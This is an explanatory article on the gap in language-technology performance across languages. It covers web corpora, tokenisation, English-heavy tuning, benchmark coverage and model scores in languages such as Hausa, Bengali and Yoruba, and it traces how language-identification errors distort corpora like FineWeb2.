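# Why language technology works worse in some languages than in others

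## What is the language gap, and which explanations compete?

Chatbots, machine translators and speech recognisers work much better in English and a few dozen other languages than in most of the world's roughly 7,000. The language gap is the difference in a system's performance between one language and another, usually English. Most researchers agree that the gap exists but disagree about its cause, which affects whether the best remedy is to collect more text, redesign the software or fund research.

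Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel, is an example of the gap. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models the same twelve medical questions in English and in Hausa. The questions concerned malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis; one described a child with malaria who could no longer drink and needed urgent care. Five of the models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, and the sixth was a large commercial model. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored every answer against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. One of them answered a good share of the Hausa questions in Swahili, a language from a different family and region, and another mostly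 gave no answer. The large model's score fell only from 2.00 to 1.75.

The study is small, with 128 answers and two graders who had no clinical training. The second grader scored the small models slightly above zero in Hausa, still far below the large one. The result counts against the idea that language models cannot handle Hausa. Why the small models fail remains unclear, because the large one differs from them in size, training text and probably much else.

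### How a language model is made

Language models are programs that learn to predict text, and they underlie chatbots and most current language technology. Making one takes five steps, and a language can fall behind at each. Bengali is a good language to follow through these steps because it has about 285 million speakers and a long written tradition. As Roy and Roy (2026) point out in *Structural Silence*, its difficulties therefore can't be explained by too few speakers or the lack of a written tradition.

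**Collecting text.** Developers build a corpus, or body of text, mostly by copying web pages. Nearly 4% of the world's people speak Bengali, but Roy and Roy put its share of web content below 0.5%, compared with about half for English. *BYOL*, a 2026 paper by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues at Microsoft, reports that twenty languages supply roughly 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

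**Tokenisation.** Before a model reads text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, gives frequent strings their own tokens, so text in a language that is rare in the tokeniser's corpus tends to be split into small fragments. Roy and Roy give the example of a programming error message, "list index out of range", which takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali. Exact counts vary between tokenisers.

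During pretraining, the model goes through the corpus predicting the next token, and the training program uses its predictions to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Models acquire most of their knowledge at this stage, as Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) note in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*. All the languages usually share one set of parameters, so a language with little text has few chances to shape them, and English text keeps changing them too. Roy and Roy estimate that English has 67 training tokens for every Bengali one, but they took the two counts from different corpora, so the figure is only an order of magnitude. Few developers set out to teach their model Bengali. Models learn some because the crawled text included it, and *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) calls this "incidental multilingualism".

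**Tuning.** Developers then train the model further on examples of requests and good answers. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that these examples are almost entirely in English. The Hausa study may show the effect of this. Two of its small models had extra medical tuning and did respectably in English, but in Hausa they did no better than general models of similar size and often did worse. Gabriel and colleagues suspect that the medical tuning was only in English, but they could not check because they had no access to the tuning data.

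**Testing.** Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026), an index of resources for 8,168 languages, found only 210 of them in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks it examined. Developers have no score to improve for a language they never test, so gaps at this last step carry over into the next model's corpus and tuning.

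Speakers also need access to the finished system. In rural Bangladesh 36.5% of people use the internet, compared with 71.4% in the towns. Many Bengali speakers therefore cannot use the large models that run in data centres, and the alternative is a small offline model of the kind that performed badly in Hausa.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers call a language high-resource if it has plenty of digital text, labelled data and tools, and low-resource if it has very little of these. Labelled data is material to which people have added the answer a program should learn, such as a translation or a note that a review is favourable.

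Most later work refers to the grading of languages in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), a paper on natural language processing (NLP), the research field behind language technology. The paper sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by counting, for each language, the datasets in two large catalogues as a measure of labelled data and the Wikipedia pages as a measure of raw text.

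| Class | Name | What the languages have | Examples | Number of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-behinds | Virtually no digital text | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 |
| 1 | Scraping-bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Navajo | 222 |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 |
| 3 | Rising stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 |
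| 4 | Underdogs | Much raw text, less labelled data than the winners | Russian, Korean | 18 |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 |

The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class. Bengali is in class 3, and about a billion people speak class 0 languages. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which has 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which has 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali had 5,500 articles and 2 datasets.

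The classes are dated, and they were always rough because they count datasets without regard to size. Zamir and colleagues argue that the web text available for many languages has changed too much since 2020, and they instead sort languages by word count in a cleaned web corpus, from "extreme-low" (up to 5 million words) to "high" (more than 100 billion). The order of the old classes has still held up well. Massoud and Ahmadi scored each language's resources out of 100, and when they paired languages from different classes, the one from the higher class scored higher 96.2% of the time. But languages within a class can differ widely, with scores in Class 0 alone ranging from 0 to 60.

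### The quarrel over "low-resource"

Massoud and Ahmadi also found that researchers had applied "low-resource" or a similar label to 1,073 languages, whose numbers of speakers range from a few hundred to over a billion. A label used this broadly gives little information about what any one language lacks.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviews 150 papers that use the term and finds four different grounds for it: political and economic circumstances; speakers, experts and access to devices and the internet; existing material such as dictionaries, data and software; and the community's say in what gets built. Its best example compares two languages from class 1. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, yet it has fairly good digital support. Kalaallisut, or Greenlandic, has about 50,000 speakers, government support and a place in schools, but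 weaker digital support. More digitised text could plausibly help Kalaallisut, but Cherokee needs new speakers, and collecting more data from the few who remain would do little to help.

Some languages have no standard spelling, so the same word appears in several forms and an already small corpus is effectively smaller. Some languages are described only in scanned pages that programs can't use directly. A shortage can also come partly from how data is labelled. Malay has about 250 million speakers on a broad count, but Massoud and Ahmadi give it a score of only 24 because dataset makers label most material from that family of closely related varieties as Indonesian, which ranks eleventh in the world.

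Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist, objects to the idea of a ladder that every language should climb. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) distinguishes standardised languages, local languages and contact languages (those used across communities), and argues that their functions and prospects differ. People who speak one language at home and write in another may have little use for a chatbot in their home language. Bird's earlier paper, *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), criticises colonial habits of thought in the field and proposes new ways of working with Indigenous communities.

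This objection matters most for remedies. The amount of text and data is still a sensible thing to measure if the question is only why a given model performs badly in a given language, as long as nobody mistakes it for a full description of the language's situation.

### What equal service could mean

A complaint that a system treats Bengali speakers unfairly may be about accuracy, cost or coverage.

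Equal accuracy means that the same question gets an equally good answer in either language, which is what the Hausa study tested.

Cost can differ between languages even when quality is equal, because companies commonly charge by the token. More tokens also mean a longer wait. If the 13-to-5 token ratio in Roy and Roy's example held for Bengali generally, a Bengali speaker could get answers as good as an English speaker's but pay 2.6 times as much for them. Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT has needed many more tokens for the same content in non-Latin scripts.

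It is also hard to say whether a model covers a language at all. A model may list a language as supported, write text that is recognisably in that language, or do useful work in it, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that these do not always go together. They asked five leading models, in 20 different wordings, which languages they supported. When each model's 20 answers were combined, the total ranged from 18 languages for one Google model to 187 each for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from 1 language to 183, depending on the wording. No major provider publishes a complete list to check these answers against. The models also do not reliably decline tasks they cannot do. On most tasks they attempted an answer well over 90% of the time, and when they failed, it was usually by giving a wrong answer.

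These aims can conflict. A company that drops its weakest languages improves its average accuracy. Adding languages to a model of fixed size may lower its performance in each language, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality.

### The competing explanations

Six explanations recur in the literature.

- **Too little good text.** The corpus holds little of the language, or what it holds is of poor quality.
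- **Sharing a model with English.** Training on one language can help performance in another (transfer) or harm it (interference), and on this account small languages get too much of the harm.
- **Hard languages, or bad cutting.** Some languages may be harder to predict by nature, or they may only look harder because tokenisers and character encodings break them into more pieces.
- **Too little research.** Researchers work mostly on English, so their methods suit English and nobody learns what other languages need.
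- **Skewed evaluation.** Benchmarks leave most languages out or test them badly, so developers neither see the gap nor gain anything by closing it.
- **Money and politics.** Companies and governments pay for languages with rich markets or official standing, and data and research follow the money.

Text, tokens and shared parameters are immediate causes, because they are part of how the model is trained. Research, evaluation and money are underlying causes, which would explain why developers trained it that way. Underlying causes act through immediate ones, so explanations at the two levels don't really compete. Roy and Roy, for instance, object to treating scarce data as a purely technical problem, arguing that decisions about funding and publication produced the scarcity. They may well be right, but a lack of text could still be what makes the model bad at Bengali. Explanations at the same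 level compete more directly. If a model fails because it has seen too few Bengali words, it needs more text, but if it fails because its tokeniser breaks those words into small fragments, it needs a new tokeniser.

The causes also reinforce one another. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and use models to grade other models' answers. Peppin and colleagues point out that both practices favour languages that already have good models.

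### What the evidence can show

Most of the evidence is correlational. Massoud and Ahmadi ranked 807 languages by how many large corpora include them and by how well a model translates them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. That fits the view that text matters, but translation quality correlated almost as strongly (0.48) with the number of benchmarks that include a language, and a test set does not teach a model to translate unless it leaks into the training data. Languages that have one resource tend to have the others, and usually institutions and money as well, so correlations like these cannot show which of them improves performance.

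Researchers can test the competing explanations by training two models that differ in only one respect, such as the tokeniser or the mix of languages, and comparing the results. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey by Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), reports that adding related languages to the training improves performance in a low-resource language but can lower it in a high-resource one. So interference can also run from small languages to big ones. Because training many large models is expensive, researchers mostly use small ones in these experiments, and the results may not carry over to commercial systems.

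An intervention starts from an existing system and adds resources or effort for one language. Zamir and colleagues tried to improve a multilingual model in Māori and in Chichewa, a language of Malawi. They cleaned and rewrote the available web text, added text machine-translated from English, continued the pretraining and tuned the model on examples. The resulting models beat strong multilingual ones by about 12% on average across twelve benchmarks. This is good evidence that extra resources and effort can narrow the gap for these two languages, but weaker evidence about why the gap existed, because the team changed several things at once.

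The underlying causes (research, evaluation and money) are the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun the last thirty years with research money spread evenly across languages. The evidence for them is mostly correlations and exceptions. Basque and Welsh, for example, have far more resources than their numbers of speakers would predict, which Massoud and Ahmadi attribute to dedicated work by institutions and communities.

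## How large is the gap, and which languages does it affect?

The strongest commercial models answer exam questions almost as well in about fifteen other widely spoken languages as they do in English. Researchers usually measure the gap with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects that several groups have translated. One translation, Global-MMLU, covers 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists scores on it in 15 languages for four Claude models, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the strongest of the four and Haiku 5.5 the smallest.

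| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Fable 5.2 scores less than 1% below its English score in every listed language except Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria. All four models score lowest in Yoruba, where Haiku 5.5 scores 13% below its English score.

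Scores expressed as a percentage of the English score make the gap look smaller than a user would find it. The table omits the English scores, but if Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba, so its wrong answers would rise from 10 in a hundred to 22. Guessing also raises scores in the languages a model handles poorly. With four options per question, a model that understood no Yoruba would still get about 25% right, or 28% of a 90% English score. Anthropic also ran the models at their highest effort setting, and a user on a lower setting may see a larger gap.

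Google's models do about as well on this kind of test. *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses a shorter version of Global-MMLU in 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 93% across all 16 and scored 95% in English.

OpenAI's o3 model scores 87.8% in Bengali and 91.2% in Italian on the company's own professional translations of MMLU, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI described GPT-5, its next flagship, as "generally on par" with earlier models on the same test. According to MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, a trade-press account, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was marginally better than o3 in eight languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Bengali, and slightly worse in French, German, Spanish, Italian and Arabic.

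### Smaller models, and languages outside the usual tests

The gap is much wider in smaller models. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages. The questions are harder than MMLU's and have ten options each. The results for South Asian languages show that a model's English score can be a poor predictor of its scores in other languages.

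| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Telugu | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 80.7 | 78.7 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 74.5 | 72.2 | 65.9 | 74.2 |
| Phi4-14B | 71.5 | 47.8 | 34.1 | 24.1 | 36.0 |
| InternLM3-8B | 40.8 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 1.5 |

Phi4, a small Microsoft model, scored nearly as high in English as OpenAI's o4-mini, which got 73.7%. But in Telugu, a language of southern India with more than 80 million speakers, o4-mini scored 69.1% and Phi4 24.1%. InternLM3 scored below 10%, the rate expected from random guessing, in all four South Asian languages, so it probably failed to give a usable answer to most questions. Scores were lowest in African languages, with some models getting as little as 0.6% in some of them but more than 75% in Western European languages.

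Individual figures in tables like this one deserve some suspicion. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in French, 59.9% in English and 45.8% in Japanese, which is not a plausible ranking of its abilities in those languages. Lower scores that recur across a whole region and many models are better evidence of a real gap.

Some of the gap disappears when a model reasons at length before it answers. Qwen3-32B scored 21 points lower in Telugu than in English when it answered directly, but 5 points lower in its reasoning mode. In Bengali, the gap with English shrank from 15 points to 9. OpenAI found something similar with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored 8 points lower in Bengali than in Italian at low reasoning effort and 4 points lower at high effort. The Bengali questions were the same at both settings, so missing knowledge can't explain all of the shortfall at low effort. Longer reasoning does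 take more time and cost more money.

Tests that cover hundreds of languages use far fewer questions for each one. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a public scoreboard, built partly at Germany's development ministry, that rates models in up to 200 languages on translation, text classification, general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. English scored highest, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese also scored high, and Swahili scored poorly for a language with so many speakers. But the automated runs used only ten questions for each combination of model, task and language. A model that gets 80% right in the long run will often score 70% or 90% on ten questions, so the monitor can show broad patterns but can't reliably rank two languages with similar scores.

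SAHARA, a 2025 benchmark, covers 517 African languages. *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* (Olofsson, 2025) reports that English was near the top on every task, while Fulfulde, Wolof, Hausa, Oromo and Kinyarwanda were consistently among the lowest. Each of those five languages has millions of speakers.

### Exams that people actually sit

Translated exams test whether a model can handle the same question in another language, but not whether it can answer the questions that speakers of that language face. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African, from school, university, professional and driving-licence exams in 86 countries. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English so that each model could answer both versions.

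They also sorted the questions by how much the answer depends on place. Region-agnostic questions, such as those in mathematics or physics, have the same answer everywhere. The figures below are the percentages of questions answered correctly, averaged over all the languages.

| Model | All questions, original language | All questions, English | Region-agnostic, original language | Region-agnostic, English |
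|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 54.5 | 59.2 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.7 | 47.0 | 37.5 | 53.8 |

The three leading models do better in the original language than in English. This is plausible for local questions, since the name of a dish or a minor historical figure may be easier to recognise in the language people normally use for it. It is harder to explain for physics questions. One likely reason is that machine translation garbled some of the English versions, in which case the comparison makes the leading models look a little better in other languages than they are. The small Llama model shows the old pattern of doing worse outside English, scoring 16 points lower on region-agnostic questions in the original language, even though any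 translation errors would lower its English score.

All the models were weaker on knowledge that people record mainly in local sources. Romanou and colleagues compared widely documented facts about a region, such as major historical events, with facts such as the names of traditional instruments or local customs. The leading models scored 14.5 points lower on average on the second group, and the open-weight models (those whose parameters are public) 14.4 points lower. GPT-5.5 scored 86.1% on the first group and 72.5% on the second, but only 63.4% on the second when it read those questions in English. A better grasp of the language would not help a model much with a fact it has never come across. Romanou and colleagues stress that averages over 91 languages conceal large differences between languages.

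### Translation and grammar

Choosing one of four answers is easier for a model than writing. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested translation and grammar in 30 languages, from English down to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. In the translation test, each model translated an English text into the other language and back. Three AI judges then compared the two English texts, so no judge had to know Fijian well. Professional annotators checked the judges' verdicts.

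The leading models still translate some languages clearly worse than others. Translation quality closely followed a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86, with the share on a logarithmic scale) and was much lower for the languages with the least web text. This gap is shrinking with each new generation of models.

The grammar test asked models whether a sentence was correct. Professional linguists wrote the sentences to test rules that English doesn't have, such as Finnish vowel harmony, which restricts the vowels that can occur together in a word. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model reached 0.36. Burkert and colleagues selected the sentences that were hardest for leading models, so models would do much better on everyday mistakes. When models were wrong, they tended to accept faulty sentences. A chatbot asked to check an official letter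 may therefore say it is fine when it isn't, even in a language where the model's Global-MMLU score is 99% of its English score.

The results probably look better than they would for the world's languages as a whole, because the team included only languages with a settled spelling and a widely accepted standard backed by an official body or similar authority. The team needed these to judge which sentences were correct. It left out Kurdish because Kurdish has two competing standards and two alphabets.

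### How the gap has changed since 2023

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it translated the MMLU benchmark with Microsoft's software and tested the model in many languages. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) repeats some of the results: 85.5% in English, 83.7% in German, 80.9% in Latvian, 78.5% in Swahili and 77.5% in Welsh. The eight-point gap between English and Welsh made it look as if GPT-4 worked almost as well even in languages with little text.

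A 2024 test gave a much less encouraging result. OpenAI and outside researchers translated ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, into five African languages. Figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Northern Sotho | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 6.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
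| GPT-4o mini | 93.9 | 76.9 | 58.5 | 42.7 | 37.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 65.8 |

Most of the questions have four options, so GPT-4 was barely better than guessing in Hausa, Amharic, Northern Sotho and Yoruba. In Swahili it was close to its English level, which makes Swahili a poor guide to African languages in general. In Yoruba, the gap with English grew from 53 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 58 with GPT-4, because English improved faster, and then halved to 29 with GPT-4o. The smaller GPT-4o mini almost matched GPT-4o in English but scored only about half as high as GPT-4o in Northern Sotho.

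A second test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 53.6% in English and 28.3% in Yoruba. In 2024, a year or two later, GPT-4o scored 81.4% and 51.1%. Whether the gap grew or shrank depends on how it is measured. It widened from 25 points to 30, but the Yoruba score rose from 53% of the English score to 63%.

The gap has narrowed considerably since then. GPT-4o's Yoruba score was 69% of its English score on ARC-Easy, while Fable 5.2's was 98.5% on Global-MMLU. The tests differ, so the 30-point difference is not an exact measure of improvement. But ARC-Easy is the easier test, so it probably did not exaggerate the earlier gap by much.

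Small models are another matter, as the Hausa results of Gabriel and colleagues show.

### One score for all the world's languages

Any assessment of how well language technology serves the world depends on how the scores for individual languages are combined. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) proposes a formula for combining them, based on utility and demand.

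Utility, *u*, is a system's performance in a language divided by the best possible performance. When the best possible performance is unknown, Blasi and colleagues divide by the score in the best-served language. Anthropic's table similarly divides each language's score by the English score.

Demand, *d*, is the language's share of the world's total need for the technology. It depends on the number of speakers, *n*, raised to a power between 0 and 1, which they call τ (the Greek letter tau):

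*d* = *n*^τ ÷ (the sum of *n*^τ over all languages)

The overall score, *M*, is the sum over all languages of *d* × *u*. It runs from 0, where nobody benefits, to 1, where every language has perfect technology. When τ is 1, a language's demand is its share of speakers, so every person counts equally. When τ is 0, *n*^τ equals 1 whatever the number of speakers, so every language counts equally. Values between 0 and 1 give a weighting between these two.

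In an invented world with three languages, the first has 1,000 million speakers and a utility of 0.9, the second 100 million and 0.6, and the third 1 million and 0.1. The overall score for the same technology depends on how the languages are weighted. Weighting them by speakers gives (1,000 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 1,101, or 0.87. Weighting them equally gives (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or 0.53. A τ of 0.5 weights them by the square roots of their numbers of speakers, in the ratio 31.6 to 10 to 1, and gives 0.81.

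The weight also determines which language developers should improve first. The next table shows how much *M* would rise if they made the technology perfect in only one of the three languages.

| τ | *M* now | Rise from perfecting the largest language | Rise from perfecting the middle language | Rise from perfecting the smallest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
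| 0 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

If every speaker counts equally, the last few improvements for a language with a billion speakers are worth far more than a large improvement for a language with one million. Counting every language equally instead gives the smallest language priority by a wide margin, while a weighting halfway between the two favours the middle-sized language, which has many speakers and is poorly served by current technology.

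Blasi and colleagues found the same shifts with real languages. Weighting by number of speakers prioritised Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, although current technology served them fairly well. Intermediate weights favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba, Kurdish and Oromo. Weighting all languages almost equally favoured those of small communities, such as North Sami in Scandinavia and Warlpiri in Australia.

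The right weight depends on what the technology is for, so no experiment can determine it. Someone who wants as many people as possible to get good answers will choose a τ near 1, while someone who worries about languages falling out of use will choose a lower one. Choosing a low τ also means assuming that every community wants the technology equally, which Bird would dispute.

Untested languages can affect the score even more than the weight does. When Blasi and colleagues did their study, the established question-answering benchmarks covered at most 17 languages, so question answering scored very low when all languages counted equally. The fifteen languages in Anthropic's table have a utility close to 1, but if the rest of the world's roughly 7,000 languages count as zero, *M* is only about 0.002. Zero is surely too low, since Fable 5.2 must work to some degree in many languages outside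 the table, but any other figure would be a guess.

Of the six technologies in the study, speech synthesis, which turns text into spoken audio, covered the most languages, at more than 630. But for the vast majority of them, the quality was about half that of the best English system.

A single utility per language also hides differences among its speakers. Using results for spoken questions, Blasi and colleagues estimated that speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania got about 10% less utility than speakers in Kenya. Systems for the spoken varieties of Arabic performed worse than those for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, which few people speak at home.

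## Is there too little good text to learn from?

A model learns a language from the text in its corpus, so the simplest explanation of the gap is that most languages have too little text, or that much of what they have is bad. The amounts differ enormously, but it is harder to establish how much of the gap they explain, because counts of web text are least reliable for the languages that have the least of it, and because those languages usually lack money, tools and researchers as well.

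### How much text each language has

Estimates of English's share of the web range from a fifth to a half. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) puts it at nearly half of all web addresses. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* gives 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%. But *WWW State of Multilingualism* (updated April 2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at only 20% of web pages. Chinese follows at 19%, while Hindi has 3.8% and Bengali 1.5%.

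Part of the disagreement comes from which sites a survey samples. OBDILCI puts Chinese at 19% of the whole web but only 2.8% of the million most visited sites, because rankings of popular sites favour European languages. But its figure for English is about the same in both, so sampling can't be the only reason that figure is so far from W3Techs's. Another likely reason is that OBDILCI counts each language version of a multilingual site. Even by its estimate, Bengali has only 1.5% of web pages, though nearly 4% of the world's people speak it.

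A language model learns only from the text that reaches its training corpus. Companies rarely publish their corpora, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe a large public one in *FineWeb2* (2025). They took 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024, set aside the roughly 40% of documents in English, and sorted the rest by language. The resulting corpus has 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. The table compares its word counts with rough numbers of speakers.

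| Language | Speakers (millions) | Words in FineWeb2 (billions) | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.4 | 1.7 | 4,200 |
| Slovak | 5 | 14.8 | 3,000 |
| Dutch | 29 | 74.6 | 2,600 |
| Russian | 250 | 589 | 2,400 |
| Vietnamese | 85 | 50.9 | 600 |
| Bengali | 285 | 6.2 | 22 |
| Hindi | 600 | 11.2 | 19 |
| Telugu | 80 | 0.9 | 11 |

Russian and Bengali have similar numbers of speakers, but Russian has 96 times as many words of text. Slovak, with five million speakers, has more than twice as many as Bengali. Vietnamese and Telugu also have similar numbers of speakers, but Vietnamese has 57 times as many words of text. Part of that gap comes from counting words, since Telugu puts into one long word what Vietnamese spreads over several, but Vietnamese still has 31 times as many documents. Vietnam is not a rich country, so national wealth can't fully explain such gaps.

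Many languages with tens of millions of speakers have less text than Telugu. Hausa, Yoruba and Somali are missing from the 80 languages with the most text in FineWeb2, a list that includes Welsh, Basque and Latin.

These amounts are small by current training standards. Penedo and colleagues note that recent large models typically train on trillions of tokens. With the tokeniser they chose, the whole Telugu corpus comes to about 3 billion tokens. Even their smallest test runs, on models far below commercial size, used 29 billion. A Telugu-only model of that kind would have to train on the same text about nine times. Developers can add books, newspapers and other text that Common Crawl lacks, but most small languages don't have much of that in digital form either.

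### From web page to corpus

At an early stage of their work, Penedo and colleagues had 2 terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana with about a million speakers. That was more than their finished corpus holds for German. When they read samples, they found that most of the text was actually in English and German. Several steps of the process had to fail together to produce this error.

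Software first downloads the stored web pages, drops known adult sites and keeps only the running text. A language identifier then labels each page. Identifiers must process billions of pages, so most are simple, fast programs that compare the short runs of letters on a page with those typical of each language. Penedo and colleagues used GlotLID, which covers 1,880 languages. A page in a language that the identifier doesn't cover is either discarded or labeled as another language.

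For a rare language, even a very accurate identifier produces mostly wrong labels. Suppose a language makes up a fraction *x* of all web pages. Call the share of its pages that the identifier finds *r* (for recall), and the share of all other pages that it wrongly gives this label *f* (for false positives). Then the share of pages with the label that really are in the language, the precision, is

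precision = *x* × *r* ÷ (*x* × *r* + (1 − *x*) × *f*)

If 100 of ten million pages are in a rare language, a language identifier that finds 95 of them and wrongly gives that label to only 0.006% of the rest will mislabel about 600 pages. Fewer than one in seven of the pages with the label will then be in the rare language. At the same error rate, a label of "English" would be right more than 99.9% of the time, because so many of the pages are in English.

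The figure of 0.006% is realistic. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports it as GlotLID's average over 1,351 languages. In the paper's harder main test, more than eighty volunteers, mostly language researchers, marked which lines of real web pages were in their own languages. The team then ran eight common identifiers on the resulting 373,230 lines, in 109 languages, and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect identifier. GlotLID scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences in the languages it covers, but 68.6 on the web lines. The best of the eight on the web lines, an older program that covers far fewer languages, scored 79.3. The two tests cover different languages, so their scores are not exactly comparable, but most of the other identifiers also scored lower on the web lines.

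Large language models don't solve this problem. On a smaller sample of mixed tests, GPT-5 scored within 2 points of GlotLID in 76 widely supported languages but 24 points below it in African languages.

Language identifiers fail on the web partly because the only clean text for training them in most small languages is religious. GlotLID therefore learns those languages from the Bible and tends to pick out religious pages. In FineWeb2, 70% of the language-and-script combinations get more than half their documents from Bible sites or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to both a real shortage of other text and the identifier's training. Nobody yet knows how much each contributes, because pages the identifier misses are never counted. The web lines in *CommonLID* have the same weakness, since the team used existing identifiers to choose the pages its volunteers saw. Some volunteers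 had almost nothing to mark because the identifiers had found so few pages in their languages.

The identifier also gives each page a confidence score, and developers discard pages that score below a cut-off. Older corpora used one confidence cut-off for every language, such as 50% or 70%. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on Swahili text filtered at different cut-offs, and the best one came from discarding 70% of the pages labelled Swahili. In Hindi, removing more pages brought no gain, and the model trained on only the highest-scoring half did worst. They settled on a rule that sets the cut-off separately for each language.

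After this, the software removes duplicates and filters out pages that look like junk: pages with very long or very short words on average, lines without final punctuation, constant repetition, or none of the language's most common words. Developers first tuned such rules on English. German words are longer than English ones and Chinese words much shorter, so an English limit on word length can remove good German text or let through bad Chinese text. Penedo and colleagues could not use the English settings for two of their three groups of rules, because in at least one of nine test languages a single rule would have removed more than three-quarters of the text or none of it.

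Cleaning can make training data worse. In a comparison of Japanese corpora, a model trained on raw Common Crawl pages scored 16.1, while one trained on HPLT2, an earlier cleaned corpus, scored 13.6. A model trained on FineWeb2 scored 21.8. Corpora that specialists built for a single language sometimes beat FineWeb2, so a general recipe still misses things that someone who knows the language would catch.

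The Dagbani failure came from the rule about common words. The team took each language's most common words from its Wikipedia, but editors of small Wikipedias often copy in English articles to translate later, and many are never translated. The list of common Dagbani words was full of English ones, so the rule accepted English pages as Dagbani. Identifiers are often trained on the same Wikipedias, which may be why they had mislabelled the pages. Once the team cleaned the Wikipedia and made a new list, the rule removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text.

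### What people find when they read the corpora

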